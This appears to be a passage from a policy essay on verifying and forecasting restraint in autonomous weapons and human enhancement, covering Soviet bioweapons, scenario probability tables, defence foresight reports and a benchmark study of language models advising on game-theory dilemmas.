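The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the real cause but could not prove it.

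Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Former participants have said they believed the Americans were cheating too, though the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. A lack of inspections can therefore encourage cheating, because it hides violations and lets a cheating state's scientists believe that the other side is also cheating.

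The Soviet case shows how hard inspections would have been, though it doesn't prove they would have failed, because nobody carried any out. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down over access to military facilities and commercial secrets. Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

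A secret enhancement programme could also operate inside ordinary hospitals and biotechnology companies, where inspections would put confidential information at risk. But a state that wanted thousands of enhanced soldiers would have to treat them, monitor them and keep them quiet, perhaps for life. Each additional patient, doctor or nurse could expose the programme, as insiders exposed Biopreparat and the Sochi fraud.

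### Is it impossible to verify autonomy?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways states could check AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet or need much more testing, but data centres with that many chips are hard to hide. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can copy models instantly and train them in secret, but this goes too far for the largest models.

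These methods help little with a drone that runs a small recognition program. Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting the computing power that goes into military AI, if research confirms that more computing power brings more danger. That link is probably weak for these weapons. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, which provides a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

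Dasdan's claim is more accurate for autonomous weapons in peacetime. No current proposal could assure the United States or China that none of the other's drones has a hidden autonomous mode. Altmann agrees that proving this in advance is practically impossible. Checking whether an army regularly uses autonomous attacks in a war is more feasible, because investigators could combine records, wreckage, reaction times and witness accounts. Vaynman and Volpe likewise recommend limits on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, though they accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

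Better analysis could make even these limited checks harder to negotiate. Daley warns that AI could extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when a state handed it over. Recordings of drone attacks, for example, might reveal how quickly operators decide and what they look for, which would still be useful a year later. A state that feared this would share less, and its rival would then have more doubts and ask for more access.

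Governments could find out how serious this problem is before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and states later built these methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Altmann's recorders need only existing software, so armies could try them in exercises now. One team could try to fake human approval while another tried to extract military secrets from the recordings.

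## How these assumptions shape scenarios of great-power competition

Nobody can yet check a rival's drones for a hidden autonomous mode, but defence ministries still have to decide what to buy for the 2030s and 2040s. Many of them use scenarios, which describe how events could unfold if certain assumptions hold. A forecast, by contrast, is an estimate of how likely something is to happen. A scenario in which China fields a particular weapon by 2035 can be useful even if China does not field it, because planners can work out in advance what they would do.

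The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which looks ahead to 2055, starts from the premise that nobody can predict the future. The ministry uses scenarios to make planners less biased and harder to surprise. But every scenario rests on assumptions, and an assumption that stays the same across the whole set is in effect a forecast. If a rival state pushes ahead in all of them, planners will prepare for several kinds of race but not for a rival that holds back.

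### Sixteen combinations and five scenarios

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or push ahead on autonomous weapons, and then choose again for human enhancement. That makes four choices with two options each, or 16 combinations.

| | Enhancement: both restrain | Enhancement: both accelerate | Enhancement: only A restrains | Enhancement: only B restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
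| Autonomy: both restrain | Restraint in both | Enhancement race only | Lone restraint | Lone restraint |
| Autonomy: both accelerate | Autonomy race only | Race in both | Lone restraint | Lone restraint |
| Autonomy: only A restrains | Lone restraint | Lone restraint | Lone restraint | Lone restraint |
| Autonomy: only B restrains | Lone restraint | Lone restraint | Lone restraint | Lone restraint |

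Restraint in both technologies could last if the states are in a stag hunt and trust each other enough, or if they expect to compete for decades and can detect cheating in time. For autonomous weapons, the states would need a way to check behaviour, such as records of human approval. An early sign of lasting restraint would be a written version of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, detailed enough to show whether it forbids a weapon like Harpy.

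Of the five scenarios, a race in autonomy alone is the closest to the present. It happens if each state expects a large gain from being the only one with the weapons, and neither believes promises about software it can't inspect. Enhancement stays slow because its benefits are small or unproven, so restraint needs little trust or verification. Rising drone budgets are weak evidence of this scenario, since the war in Ukraine gives every army a reason to buy drones. Stronger evidence would be one government dropping a requirement for human approval and its rival citing that decision when it drops its own.

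A race in enhancement alone would require two unlikely things to happen together. The states would have to trust or verify each other's limits on autonomy well enough to keep people in charge of attacks, and someone would have to find an enhancement that gives those people a large advantage. The states would also have to distrust each other on enhancement, which is plausible because medical tests miss so much. The first sign might be a military trial of brain implants in healthy volunteers, especially if the volunteers clearly outperformed people using ordinary controls.

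The same discovery could lead to a race in both technologies if the limits on autonomy had failed. Each state would either expect to gain by accelerating regardless of what its rival did, or be so sure the rival would accelerate that it saw no point in waiting. Secrecy would make this worse because neither state could show that it had stopped. Planners might see the race coming if armies began moving brain interfaces for controlling drone swarms from laboratories into ordinary units.

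In each of the remaining 12 combinations, at least one state restrains alone in at least one technology. A state may do this knowingly, as Germany did when it limited Pervitin for the sake of its own troops. In that case the two states have different payoffs, and trust hardly matters. The sign would be a government that keeps its limit after its rival has openly abandoned the same one. A state may also restrain alone because it trusts too much and its checks are too slow. The United States was in something like this position while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In such cases there may be no early sign, only a late one such as a defector or a captured drone.

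Lone restraint also includes two combinations in which each state specialises in one technology. A might keep people in charge of attacks and enhance those people, while B automates its attacks but doesn't enhance its soldiers. Each would hold back on one technology and push ahead with the other, so each could truthfully accuse the other of starting a race.

The grid is crude because most real decisions are partial and the combinations change over time. A state that finds that it alone is holding back will often start building, so some of these 12 cells may be stages on the way to a race.

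### Why it matters whether the choices are linked

Suppose a planner thinks that states A and B each have a 60 percent chance of holding back on a given technology. If they decide independently, the chance that both hold back is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. But if B watches A and holds back nine times in ten when A does, the chance is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. For independent choices to give the same result, each state's chance of holding back would have to be about 73 percent.

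This can happen even if B is no more peaceful overall. If B shows restraint only 15 percent of the time when A accelerates, its total chance of restraint is still 60 percent (0.54 + 0.4 × 0.15). Mutual acceleration also becomes more likely, rising from 16 to 34 percent, while the chance that only one side shows restraint falls from 48 to 12 percent.

The table applies these figures to both technologies, assuming that decisions about one don't affect decisions about the other.

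| Scenario | Independent choices | Linked choices |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in both | 13% | 29% |
| Autonomy race only | 6% | 18% |
| Enhancement race only | 6% | 18% |
| Race in both | 3% | 12% |
| Lone restraint in at least one | 73% | 23% |

A planner who ignored the fact that states watch each other would therefore spend most of the time preparing for cases where only one state holds back. The links between states' choices depend partly on verification, because a state can only match behaviour it can see. Better monitoring makes it less likely that one state will hold back while the other secretly accelerates, but some of those cases will become races instead of mutual restraint. An event that alarmed both governments, such as an accident, could link their choices even without monitoring.

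Using 60 percent for both technologies isn't realistic. If each state had a 40 percent chance of holding back on autonomy and a 90 percent chance of holding back on enhancement, and all the choices were independent, the chance of a race in autonomy alone would be 29 percent, and the chance of a race in enhancement alone would be less than 0.2 percent. These inputs are guesses too, but they show why a planner might reasonably give the two races very different amounts of attention.

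### What published scenarios assume about rivals

The British ministry's scenarios allow for restraint, but mainly as a result of better relations in general. The ministry outlines four possible worlds, which differ in whether power stays with states or spreads to companies, cities and other groups, and in whether these actors mostly cooperate or compete. It then describes five pathways towards these worlds and lists signs that each is under way. In one pathway, climate disasters, a new pandemic and other shared threats push states to cooperate, and the signs include new arms control talks among the major powers. In another, arms control talks fail, trade breaks down and a devastating regional war follows.

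None of the signs listed for the five pathways mentions autonomous weapons or human enhancement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972 while they were still competing almost everywhere else, yet the pathways make it easy to assume that rivals must become friendlier before they can agree on limits. If planners dropped this assumption, they could add a pathway in which China and the United States remain hostile but agree on one narrow limit, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

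The full edition, *GST 7* (2024), treats progress in both technologies largely as background. It expects autonomous systems to become more prominent in battle and armed forces to keep exploring human augmentation, and says that prosthetics might exceed natural human abilities within 30 years. It also expects augmentation to spread through civilian society as prices fall. If that happens, a rival's companies would develop much of what a later government would need to pursue military enhancement, even if its armed forces had held back.

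More than 10,000 people contributed to the British study, and its team included officers and officials from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. The countries it names as partners in foresight work include India, Japan and the United States, but not China or Russia, so its view of those two governments' intentions probably comes mostly from outsiders. The 2018 edition was more openly competitive about enhancement. According to The Week's *Robots and ‘enhanced’ humans to fight future wars*, it suggested that states willing to adopt such technologies could gain an advantage over their adversaries, though governments would need to set moral and legal limits.

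NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, which advises allied leaders but is not official policy, starts from an assumption closer to a race. One of its six main trends is "the race for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and quantum superiority", as NATO announced in April 2025. The technologies it covers include autonomous systems and human enhancement, according to *Race for AI, quantum to shape future of science and tech* (Şanlı, 2025). But states can race for the best AI without racing to remove people from decisions to attack. Two states could compete fiercely over software that finds tanks while both still require an officer to approve each strike, a possibility that planners will overlook if they treat the two races as one.

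*Techno Warfare 2035* (Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues, 2023) most clearly assumes that the rival will accelerate. The report, written by five officers studying at the US Army War College, consists of forecasts with percentages attached. The officers consider it "almost certain" (86 to 99 percent likely) that several armed forces will field weapons with the human out of the loop by 2035. They expect fixed defences to come first, because these have the least time to react. They argue that once one country fields such weapons, it will be difficult or impossible to stop others from following.

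Their evidence suggests this forecast had partly come true before they made it. Elsewhere in the report, they describe Azerbaijan's use in 2020 of flying munitions that could select and attack targets without a person controlling them at the time. The forecast is more informative if it means great powers will use such weapons widely, but then it depends heavily on what each power expects of the others. Suppose the probability that the United States would remove humans from targeting decisions is 95 percent if China does and 50 percent if China doesn't. If China is 95 percent likely to do so, the overall probability for the United States is 93 percent, which is "almost certain" on the officers' scale. If China is only 30 percent likely to do so, that probability falls to 64 percent, which is "likely" on the same scale.

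The officers also think wars between technologically advanced states will almost certainly be wars of attrition, because both sides will adapt too quickly for either to gain a decisive advantage. This is a reason to consider restraint, since an arms race that ends in stalemate leaves both states worse off than if they had avoided it. But the officers conclude that the United States should train its leaders to compete.

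Their forecast for enhancement is weaker. Carlson and colleagues give a 71 to 85 percent chance that China will lead the world in gene editing for military purposes by 2030, and the same chance that widespread use will begin that year. But they say that giving soldiers the desired traits without dangerous side effects is more than five to ten years away. Counting from 2023, that makes widespread use in 2030 look optimistic. Their evidence includes John Ratcliffe's vague accusation about Chinese super-soldiers. If China is not racing to edit soldiers' genes, an American programme set up to compete with it could start such a race.

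The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report* goes further in one of its scenarios, in which potential adversaries test genetically modified soldiers in proxy wars and exploit "ethical asymmetries" to weaken treaties. The scenario is legitimate, and it might help planners learn to spot such soldiers, but in it only one side holds back. A version in which the adversary feared the same of the United States would be at least as useful, because Chinese writers have already expressed that fear.

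*The future of global conflict*, by the peace research group Project Ploughshares, makes nearly the opposite assumption. It predicts that regulation, ethical objections and technical difficulties will delay military uses of autonomy and human augmentation until 2035–2040 or later. That timeline is plausible for implants and gene editing, but it already looks too late for autonomous weapons, given Harpy and the reported use of Ukraine's Hornet drones. If technical difficulties are the main cause of the delay, it will end when engineers solve them.

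### Language models as simulated leaders

Some researchers now ask language models to make the choices that a scenario's author would otherwise make. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short dilemmas. In one, the defence minister of a medium-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival makes the same decision. The text describes the four outcomes in words and ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deploying them quickly.

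The researchers began with about 1,600 entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to pick out the risks that involved several parties, match them to six standard games and write a story for each match. GPT-5.1 then graded the stories for realism and fit with the game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. In the main test, one model chose for both sides. It succeeded if its choices produced the highest combined payoff, which in the dilemma about autonomous weapons means that both sides accept limits.

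The models succeeded 61 percent of the time overall, but their success rates differed greatly. The table shows the rates for six of the models in three of the games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
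| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

A purely self-interested player should cooperate more readily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash does, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperate more readily in the prisoner's dilemma. The stories differ from game to game, so their subject matter may explain part of this result. Still, it suggests that some models respond more to a story's moral tone than to its incentives.

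The models' answers also depended on how the researchers stated the payoffs. Adding numbers to the stories lowered the models' success rate by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, it made them 7.7 points more likely to make choices that neither player could improve on alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both accelerate. GPT-5 models were among those that changed most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some others hardly changed. With only the payoffs and no story, the models made the self-interested choice in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A minister can therefore get different advice about the same incentives depending on whether they describe the problem as a story or as a table of numbers.

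These results are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. The models were advising someone who faced a single decision, knew the rival's payoffs and had no history with the rival. Real leaders also have to worry about allies, voters, generals and later consequences. The story about autonomous weapons states that the limits are verifiable, but verifying them is the hardest part of the real problem. Two people checked a sample of 30 stories and mostly agreed about which game each one represented, but GPT-5.1 wrote and graded the whole set, so one model determined what counted as a realistic dilemma throughout. Companies have already withdrawn two of the tested models, and newer ones may answer differently.

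The scoring is also a questionable guide to good advice. It counts acceleration in a prisoner's dilemma as a failure, although that is the standard answer in a single round. Each model played against itself, so a cooperative model always met a cooperative rival, and the two sides' choices were linked much more tightly than real states' choices are likely to be. When different models played each other, the average success rate was 6 points lower, and the drop was largest for the most cooperative models. If Claude Opus 4.5 advised one defence minister and Grok 4.1 Fast advised the other, the first state would usually hold back while the second accelerated.

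Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the prompts for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the success rate from 62 to 93 percent, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In games of chicken, contracts increased the share that ended in disaster for both sides from 6 to 38 percent. The models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way. Human leaders might behave differently, but a government that promises restraint in a crisis has reason to worry that its rival will react the same way.

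Armed forces may want to use these models in wargames because they are cheap and can play the same crisis thousands of times, but more repetitions would not correct a bias in how the organisers described the rival. The organisers could test for such a bias by running each crisis with and without stated payoffs, swapping the names of the two countries, and having different models play the two sides. If "China" accelerated more often than "the United States" when both faced identical choices, the difference would reflect how the model represents China, and the organisers could not treat it as evidence of Chinese intentions.
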